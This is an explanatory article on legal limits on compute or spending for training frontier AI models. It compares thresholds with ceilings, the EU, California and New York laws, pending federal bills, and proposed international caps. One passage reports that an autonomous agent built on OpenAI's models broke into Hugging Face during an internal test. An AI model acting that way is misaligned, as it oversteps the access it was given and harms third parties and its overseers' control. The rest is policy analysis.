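# Legal limits on compute or spending for training frontier AI models

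## What would it mean to limit frontier AI by compute or spending?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In late 2026 the leading examples were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 broke GPT-6 Astra's record on an index of general capability (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A small number of companies build such models, using enormous amounts of computation. A government that wanted to hold frontier AI back could regulate the finished models, for example by banning certain capabilities, or it could set a legal maximum on the computation or money that a developer may put into its models.

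### Training, inference and compute

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts these weights. In pre-training, the first and traditionally by far the largest stage, the developer runs the model on a huge and varied body of data and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions, which gives the model its general knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example with smaller specialised datasets, with human ratings of its answers, or by teaching it to use software tools. Customers and the developer then run the finished model to produce output, which is called inference. A single answer takes very little calculation compared with training, but serving hundreds of millions of users can take more in total than training did.

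All of these activities use compute. The word can refer to hardware, as the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, but in a legal limit it means the amount of calculation. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that hardware performs per second. The article compares compute to the distance a car travels; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Because the totals are so large, specialists write 1e26 for a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that an ordinary laptop would need 30 million years to perform 1e27 FLOP.

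Lawmakers are interested in training compute because of what researchers call scaling laws. When developers increase compute along with the number of weights and the amount of data, the model makes fewer errors on material it has not seen before, and the improvement is smooth enough to predict. It is harder to predict what the model will be able to do in practice. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance jumped at about 2e22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* still considers training compute a reasonable basis for estimating what a model can do. Because compute costs money, a developer's budget is also a rough guide.

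However, training compute is only loosely linked to capability. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and the article cites estimates that this algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI. Around September 2024, researchers developed new post-training techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many tasks, including coding. Epoch expected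 this drop in training compute to be temporary.

### How large are the largest runs?

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used for a training run (one continuous process of fitting a model to data), so most figures come from outsiders. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 (2023) took about 2e25 FLOP, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (2024) 3.8e25 and GPT-4.5 (2025) 6.4e25. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI placed above 1e26, at 4.6e26. The largest published estimate as of September 2025 was about 5e26, for its successor Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

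Some of these numbers are much more reliable than others. For Llama, Epoch AI could estimate compute from the number of parameters (essentially the weights) and the size of the dataset. For Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, it had to infer compute from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that Epoch puts at 6e25 based on test scores could therefore easily be above 1e26.

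There is even less information about the training compute of the leading models of 2026, because their developers have published no FLOP figures. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip most developers use for training. But calculating total compute from the number of chips also requires knowing how long they ran and how much of their speed the developer managed to use. The other usual method is to estimate compute from the model's size, which OpenAI has not disclosed, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

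A single training run is also only part of what a developer does with its chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The uncertainty in these estimates is wide, especially for DeepMind. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. A company with one million H100s could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once.

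### Thresholds, ceilings and quantity limits

A law can use a compute figure as a threshold or a ceiling. A threshold is a figure above which duties such as testing or reporting begin. A developer may exceed the threshold if it fulfils those duties. The European Union's AI Act contains a threshold, as did President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked. A ceiling, which many sources call a cap, is a figure that a developer may not legally exceed. A quantity limit is a legal maximum on the number of things someone makes or owns, such as aircraft, models, chips or data centres.

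The same number has very different effects depending on whether a legislature uses it as a threshold or a ceiling. Extrapolating from past growth, Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A threshold of 1e26 FLOP would require the developers of those models to file reports and run tests, while a ceiling at that level would prohibit them from training the models with that much compute.

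The literature uses "threshold" and "ceiling" inconsistently, so it is safer to look at what happens above the figure than at its name. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a technical paper on enforcing international AI agreements, defines a "compute threshold" as the quantity above which a violation of the agreement becomes possible, which is closer to a ceiling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions an "initial ceiling" that triggers closer scrutiny once a developer crosses it, which is a threshold, although the regime it proposes would stop runs above the figure altogether. The paper also lists quotas on compute use separately from limits on chip production, a useful distinction because a developer can get very different amounts of calculation out of the same number of chips.

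### What a ceiling can attach to

The most obvious thing to limit is the single training run, since this is the step that produces a larger model. Legislators would still have to define what counts as part of the run. Most published estimates cover only the final round of pre-training, whereas the AI Act counts compute from all activities meant to improve the model before its release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of artificial training data. A ceiling on the final run alone would not limit experiments or inference.

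A limit on a company's total yearly compute or spending would also cover experiments and failed training runs. If the total included inference, a company with a popular product would use up its allowance serving customers, while a rival with few customers could devote nearly all of the same allowance to building new models.

A legislature could avoid this by limiting only the share of compute that a company uses for capabilities research (work that makes models more capable). Customers and safety research would then be unaffected. But capabilities research is hard to separate from safety research. Brockman told an interviewer that a great deal of Astra's compute went into safety and alignment, which means making the model behave as intended. Some of the training that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, so a company and its regulator may well classify the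 same compute differently. A limit on the share would also let capabilities research grow along with a company's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so the amount allowed under a 50% cap would have quadrupled in each of those years too.

A ceiling can apply to the speed of the hardware, in FLOP/s, instead of the amount of calculation. One advantage is that chips are physical objects, but such a ceiling doesn't limit how long they run. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 1e20 FLOP/s as a figure from regulatory proposals for clusters, the groups of linked chips on which developers train. At full speed, such a cluster would complete 1e26 FLOP in about 12 days and 1e27 in about 116 days. In practice it would take longer, but a developer willing to wait would still reach those totals. A ceiling on the hardware that a developer owns would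 barely affect OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies in the field, because they own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Finally, a ceiling can apply to spending. Companies already keep accounts, and the US Congress has capped spending on large programmes before, most notably the F-22 fighter aircraft. The range of possible sums is wide. Training Grok 4 cost around $500 million by Epoch AI's estimate, while OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, a hundred times as much. A fixed ceiling would also loosen over time, because a dollar buys more FLOP every year.

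### Three rules compared

Suppose a country could limit each developer to 1e27 FLOP for all training in a year, 1e26 FLOP for any single training run, or two training runs a year. The yearly allowance is about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. The per-run ceiling is about five times the estimate for GPT-4, but xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4 would both have exceeded it.

| Developer's plan for the year | Total compute | Yearly allowance of 1e27 | Ceiling of 1e26 per run | Limit of two runs |
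|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 1e27 | 1e27 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ten runs of 1e26 | 1e27 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Fifty runs of 1e26 | 5e27 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Two runs of 1e28 | 2e28 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

The yearly allowance limits a developer's total compute and lets the developer decide how to divide it. A company that wants the most capable model will probably save its compute for one big run, but its experiments count against the same allowance. If it uses half of the 1e27 FLOP on experiments, it has 5e26 left for the final run, about as much as it took to train Grok 4. This would severely restrict the largest companies, since fifty runs the size of GPT-4 add up to 1e27 FLOP.

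The per-run ceiling limits the size of each run, but a developer may repeat runs of that size as often as its chips permit. A developer could also train up to 1e26 FLOP, stop, and begin a "new" run from the resulting weights. After ten rounds, a single model would have been trained with 1e27 FLOP in total. A legislature can close this gap by adding up all the compute that went into a model, as the AI Act does for its threshold. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, instead treated a model as new if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3e25 FLOP. Epoch AI also asks whether the compute for a larger model should count towards a smaller model that learns from text the larger one wrote, but leaves the question open.

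The limit of two runs restricts the number of training runs but not their size, so both could be ten or a hundred times larger than any previous run. It even gives developers a reason to make each run larger, because they are allowed so few. It would also need to exempt small experiments, because a research team could otherwise use up the year's quota in a morning.

A legislature could combine these rules. For example, a ceiling of 1e26 per run and a yearly allowance of 1e27 would permit at most ten full-sized runs a year. But no combination of them restricts the methods developers use. If algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, it is equivalent to a tenfold increase after about two and a half years, and a run of 1e26 could then produce what previously took 1e27.

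A ceiling on compute or spending has to pass three tests. First, it must be lawful, which depends on whether a government may limit how much computation a private company performs or how much of its own money it spends on it. Second, someone other than the developer must be able to measure compliance, although outsiders have so far had to guess how much compute was used to train many of the leading models. Third, it must limit capability in practice, which depends on whether developers would build less capable models or reach the same capability by a route that the ceiling leaves open.

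## Does any law already set a ceiling?

The European Union, California and New York have all written compute thresholds into law, but developers may exceed any of them. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act). Both states use 1e26 FLOP, the same figure as in the earlier Executive Order 14110, issued by President Biden, and California's SB 1047, neither of which is in force.

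| Measure | Compute figure | Money figure | What begins above the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 1e26 FLOP, or 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 1e25 FLOP | None | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 1e26 FLOP | $100 million of training compute | Safety plan and shutdown capability before training |
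| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 1e26 FLOP | $500 million in yearly revenue, for the fuller duties | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | 1e26 FLOP | $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar duties, with a shorter deadline for incident reports |

### The European Union's powers

The EU has the lowest compute threshold and the strongest powers. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also classify a model below the threshold the same way, for example because of its capabilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold.

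A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 1e25 FLOP or of learning that a model will cross it. Companies reserve chips for a large run well in advance, so they will often have to notify the Commission before training ends. They must also test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce any systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

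These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

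The Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market or into service. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the duty to notify can begin during training, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle. The Commission could therefore learn of a run of 1e28 FLOP while it was still under way. But its clearest means of stopping a developer is to keep the finished model out of the EU. That threat is serious for a company that hopes to recover its training costs from European customers, but much weaker for one that wants the model for its own research outside Europe.

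### Thresholds in the American states

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 1e26 FLOP and clusters capable of 1e20 FLOP/s, but it did not cap the size of either. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

SB 1047 would have applied earlier in a model's development than the laws that followed it. Before starting to train a model above both the bill's compute and cost thresholds, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models. A developer that met the bill's requirements could still have trained a model of any size.

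Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a later California Assembly analysis, he agreed that developers should have to adopt safety protocols but wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. This objection would weigh more heavily against a ceiling. A badly placed threshold leaves some dangerous models unregulated and burdens some harmless ones with paperwork, and a ceiling set at the same point would forbid those harmless models altogether.

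SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Developers of models above 1e26 FLOP must publish information about a model when they release it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company could train a model with 1e28 FLOP in California without anyone's permission, as long as it published the required documents and followed its framework.

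New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act replaces the spending test with a revenue test and drops the prohibition. The new test covers different companies, since a well-funded start-up with hardly any customers could spend billions on training and stay below the $500 million revenue threshold.

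Illinois joined them more recently with SB 315, a frontier model safety bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the bill passed shortly before Congress received its own large draft in June 2026.

### Federal bills that would test or block models

Congress has enacted no comparable law. One of the older proposals is S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme for advanced AI within 90 days. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills, "advanced" means trained with more than 1e26 operations, though the energy secretary could propose another definition for Congress to approve. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the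 fine for non-compliance as at least $1 million a day. The duty is to take part in the tests, so this figure of 1e26 is also a threshold rather than a ceiling. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the bill as proposed in February 2026.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" among the defined terms, the same two categories as in SB 53. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). During that time, a state could not have imposed its own compute ceiling,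 even though the federal government was not proposing one.

The draft was never introduced as a whole, but on 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors from both parties introduced its provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from that week, notes that this was only seven weeks after the draft. The bill's override of state law was narrower than the draft's. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes it as a bar on "new substantive obligations" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state limit on training compute would not obviously fall under any of these.

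On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter laws. Obernolte has not formally joined her on it. By early December the bill had two competitors, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from the House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. The two competitors would also leave stronger state laws in place.

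The three differ in when the government would step in. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated a similar approach, licences for powerful models, in 2023. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any use, even internal. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. A developer that trained an enormous model could therefore come into conflict with any of the three because of what the model did in tests, not because of its size.

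A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in compute to train, at US cloud prices. If the operator offers the system to others, the bill would apply only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order such a system slowed or shut down after an incident, and defying an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

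The $100 million threshold would determine which systems the department may shut down, but a company could spend ten times as much without breaking the law. The bill may not cover the kind of event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

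### A temporary ceiling at 1e25 FLOP

One pending bill contains a temporary compute ceiling. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would immediately pause work on "advanced AI systems", which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with 1e25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

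The Sanders–Casar pause uses the same figure as the EU, but it would bar developers from training another model of GPT-4's size. Grok 4's training compute was about fifty times the limit. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, calls the figure a "hard computational ceiling", which is accurate while the pause lasts.

The length of the pause is hard to predict because the bill ties its end to an event instead of a date. A president who supported the bill might have the department running within a year or two. One who opposed it could avoid regulating AI by leaving the department's posts empty, but that would also keep the ban on large training runs in place.

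After the pause, 1e25 would become a threshold. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This goes further than the MONITOR Act, because the department would see the plans and could object to a run before it started. The department might then refuse every run above some size, but that would be its choice under its own rules.

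*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, sets no compute figure for its permanent ban. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also qualify. The ban would apply to the property that worries the sponsors, but a developer cannot be sure before training whether a model will have it. Developers can calculate planned compute in advance, so the 1e25 threshold is much easier to apply to a run that has not begun.

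The sponsors present the pause as something the companies have already promised. Their first announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), cites statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind. Those promises let each company judge its own safeguards, but the bill would take that judgement away from them. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

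The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes two AI company employees who support the bill, a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself. But the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also takes superintelligence seriously, declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that others object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would take effect whether or not one was reached.

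Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill remains in committee.

### A power to limit inputs

The SAFE AI Act draft could lead to a ceiling in another way. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development and with AI systems that improve themselves.

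"Inputs" could certainly include compute, and perhaps money, chips or data. The draft does not fix an amount, and its wording has the companies themselves "specify" the bounds. If CAISI could reject a bound as too generous, the draft would create a ceiling that officials could tighten or loosen without a new act of Congress. Otherwise, a company might specify the compute it already planned to use.

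Another weakness is that most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once to halt a model. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would be about eleven times larger by then.

Among the federal proposals current at the end of 2026, only the Sanders–Casar bill would itself stop training above a stated amount of compute, while only the SAFE draft would let a regulator impose such a limit later.

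### Limits on data centres

Other proposals would restrict the data centres used for training. On 25 March 2026, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, in the Senate, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing it. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*.

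This would cap the number of data centres at however many exist when the moratorium begins. Covering upgrades matters because operators could otherwise replace old chips with faster ones in the same buildings. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the measure as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but development could continue in the existing centres. A million H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed would complete 1e27 FLOP in about a month, and OpenAI can already use more chips than that. The moratorium would slow the growth of companies' chip totals in the United States, but it would restrict the companies that already have the most chips less than it would restrict rivals that still need to build.

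Local voters have adopted their own restrictions. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that in November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Landes counts about 33 passed, out of roughly 45 on the ballot, and says that the main concerns were electricity bills, noise and pressure on local infrastructure. A company that loses a site in one town can look for another elsewhere, and a vote about noise is weak evidence of how large a model the voters would allow.

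The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act was the data-centre bill that had got furthest in Congress. It would change federal permitting and have the energy regulator protect consumers from the costs data centres add to the grid, but it would not stop construction. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it, with amendments and a vote on final passage still to come.

### After the November 2026 elections

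The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. They hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, which Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. The poll asked about AI and data centres together, so it doesn't show how many of these voters would support a limit on training.

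A law would still need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. With full attendance, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Even an ordinary Senate bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate. At the United Nations in September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A bill that immediately paused American training would be very hard to reconcile with that position. Testing and shutdown powers have better prospects, since the SAFE draft and the Kill Switch Act each have a Republican sponsor.

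Congress also has little time left to pass the current bills. Any that have not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then. Members of the new Congress will first have to settle who is in charge of AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

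Lau and colleagues think states may move faster. Democrats won full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships. The three-year override in the June draft would have hindered a state compute ceiling, but the frontier AI bills Democrats are now promoting in Congress would leave stricter state laws in place.

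## What compute ceilings have been proposed, and how high are they?

The Sanders–Casar bill would stop training at 1e25 FLOP, but only until a new federal department is operating. Researchers have proposed ceilings that would last much longer, in one case possibly for decades. Most limit the size of a single training run, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest. Proposals from 2026 would instead limit how much of its compute a company may use to make models more capable.

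### Ceilings on a single run

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for controlling AI by international agreement. Four specify a compute ceiling, and the other four deal mainly with verification and leave the figure open. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets the lowest ceiling, 1e24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 1e25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* attributes the highest ceiling, 1e27 FLOP, to both *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Both proposals also limit how fast hardware may calculate.

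| Proposal (all 2025) | Ceiling on training compute | Ceiling on processing speed | Licensing or monitoring begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1e24 FLOP, or 1e23 for further training of older models | None | 1e22 FLOP, or more than 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1e25 FLOP | None | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 1e27 FLOP | 1e19 FLOP/s | 1e25 FLOP, or 1e17 FLOP/s |
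| Aguirre | 1e27 FLOP | 1e20 FLOP/s | 1e25 FLOP, or 1e18 FLOP/s |

The 1e25 figure in the second row is uncertain. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite it only as an example from other regulatory proposals, where crossing it leads to closer scrutiny. *How to Catch a GPU* lists it as a prohibition. Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so a prohibition may well be what Al Ramiah and colleagues intended. They focus more on how the level should change, suggesting that an expert panel revise it regularly and adjust it whenever a new model matches the previous best performance with less compute.

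A ceiling of 1e24 FLOP is a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. It would also rule out models that used much less compute than GPT-4. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4e24 FLOP and that gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used about 5e24. They count between 50 and 100 models above 1e24 by mid-2025. A ceiling of 1e25 would allow DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B but not GPT-4.

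A ceiling of 1e27 would have allowed every model with a published compute estimate as of September 2025, since the largest, Grok 4, used about half that much. No figures have been published for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the ceiling would forbid any of them. If training compute had kept growing fivefold per year after Grok 4, the largest run would have passed 1e27 about five months later.

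The two highest proposals differ more than they first appear to, because Aguirre's speed ceiling is ten times Miotti's. An H100 performs roughly 1e15 FLOP/s, so Miotti's limit of 1e19 FLOP/s is the top speed of about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's limit of 1e20 FLOP/s is that of about 100,000. At 40% of top speed, hardware at Aguirre's limit would reach 1e27 FLOP in about ten months, while hardware at Miotti's limit would take nearly eight years. In one year, hardware at Miotti's limit would complete about 1.3e26 FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4. For a developer unwilling to train one model for years, Miotti's proposal is therefore closer to a ceiling of 1e26 FLOP than 1e27, unless the developer can get around the speed limit by linking several sites.

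### Why 1e24?

MIRI's draft agreement would not restrict training runs below 1e22 FLOP. Before a run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. It could use only approved methods. Training runs above 1e24 FLOP would be illegal.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute and money. The agreement would bind the few companies that can pay for a record-breaking run, as well as the many firms and universities that could spend a million dollars on one.

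A hardware limit would complement the training limits: nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that they would take about a week to reach 1e22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring should begin, and two years to reach the ceiling of 1e24, which is unusually long for a training run.

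Models trained before the agreement would stay legal, even those above the ceiling. Many have publicly available weights, so governments could not stop people from using them. Anyone who trained an older model further could use at most 1e23 FLOP. Without this limit, a developer could add almost 1e24 FLOP to a model already well above the ceiling. The limit applies to each run, and the draft's definitions do not expressly add successive runs together. A developer could therefore ask to do a second run of 1e23 FLOP, and it would be up to the inspectors to refuse.

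The parties could change all of these figures without renegotiating the agreement. A technical body would propose changes, and its director could impose one immediately if waiting posed a security risk. An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless the council in charge, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, approved it. The technical body could also authorise runs above the 1e24 ceiling for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

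### Reasons for going below existing models

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but a developer can measure a model's capabilities only after training it, and by then the model may be impossible to contain. No one knows how much compute it would take to train such a model. Scaling laws don't provide the answer, partly because they hold only if methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

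MIRI did not consider the models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense, but thought they might be close. It noted that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI was also planning an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If many people had access to such a system, a ban on AI research would be much harder to enforce. MIRI compared the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argued that the driver should brake hard.

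MIRI also expected the agreement to take one to two years to come into force, and training methods would improve in the meantime. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a run of 1e24 FLOP would then match a run of about 9e24 FLOP using 2025 methods, which is more than twice the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. A ceiling set at the compute used for the best models of 2025 would therefore have let developers train much more capable models as soon as it took effect.

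Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods, though they acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Without that ban, a government would have to lower the ceiling threefold every year to hold capabilities constant. After four years the ceiling would be close to 1e22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in little more than a week.

They also point out that arms control treaties have set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. These are good precedents for the principle, although governments owned the ships and warheads, whereas private companies own most frontier models. The AI agreement is less strict in one respect, because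 it lets people keep models that exceed its ceiling.

MIRI acknowledges it is betting that 1e24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with methods that existed before the agreement, and that 1e22 FLOP is too little even with methods developed illegally afterwards.

### Objections to such a low ceiling

When MIRI posted its reasoning on the online forum LessWrong, one reader hoped the proposal would succeed but warned that policymakers might dismiss it as far outside the accepted range. The reader suspected that lawmakers had chosen their own figures for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI's proposed ceiling is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, but this comparison understates the gap. The EU's figure is only a threshold, so its counterpart in the draft agreement is the monitoring level of 1e22, a thousandth of the EU's figure.

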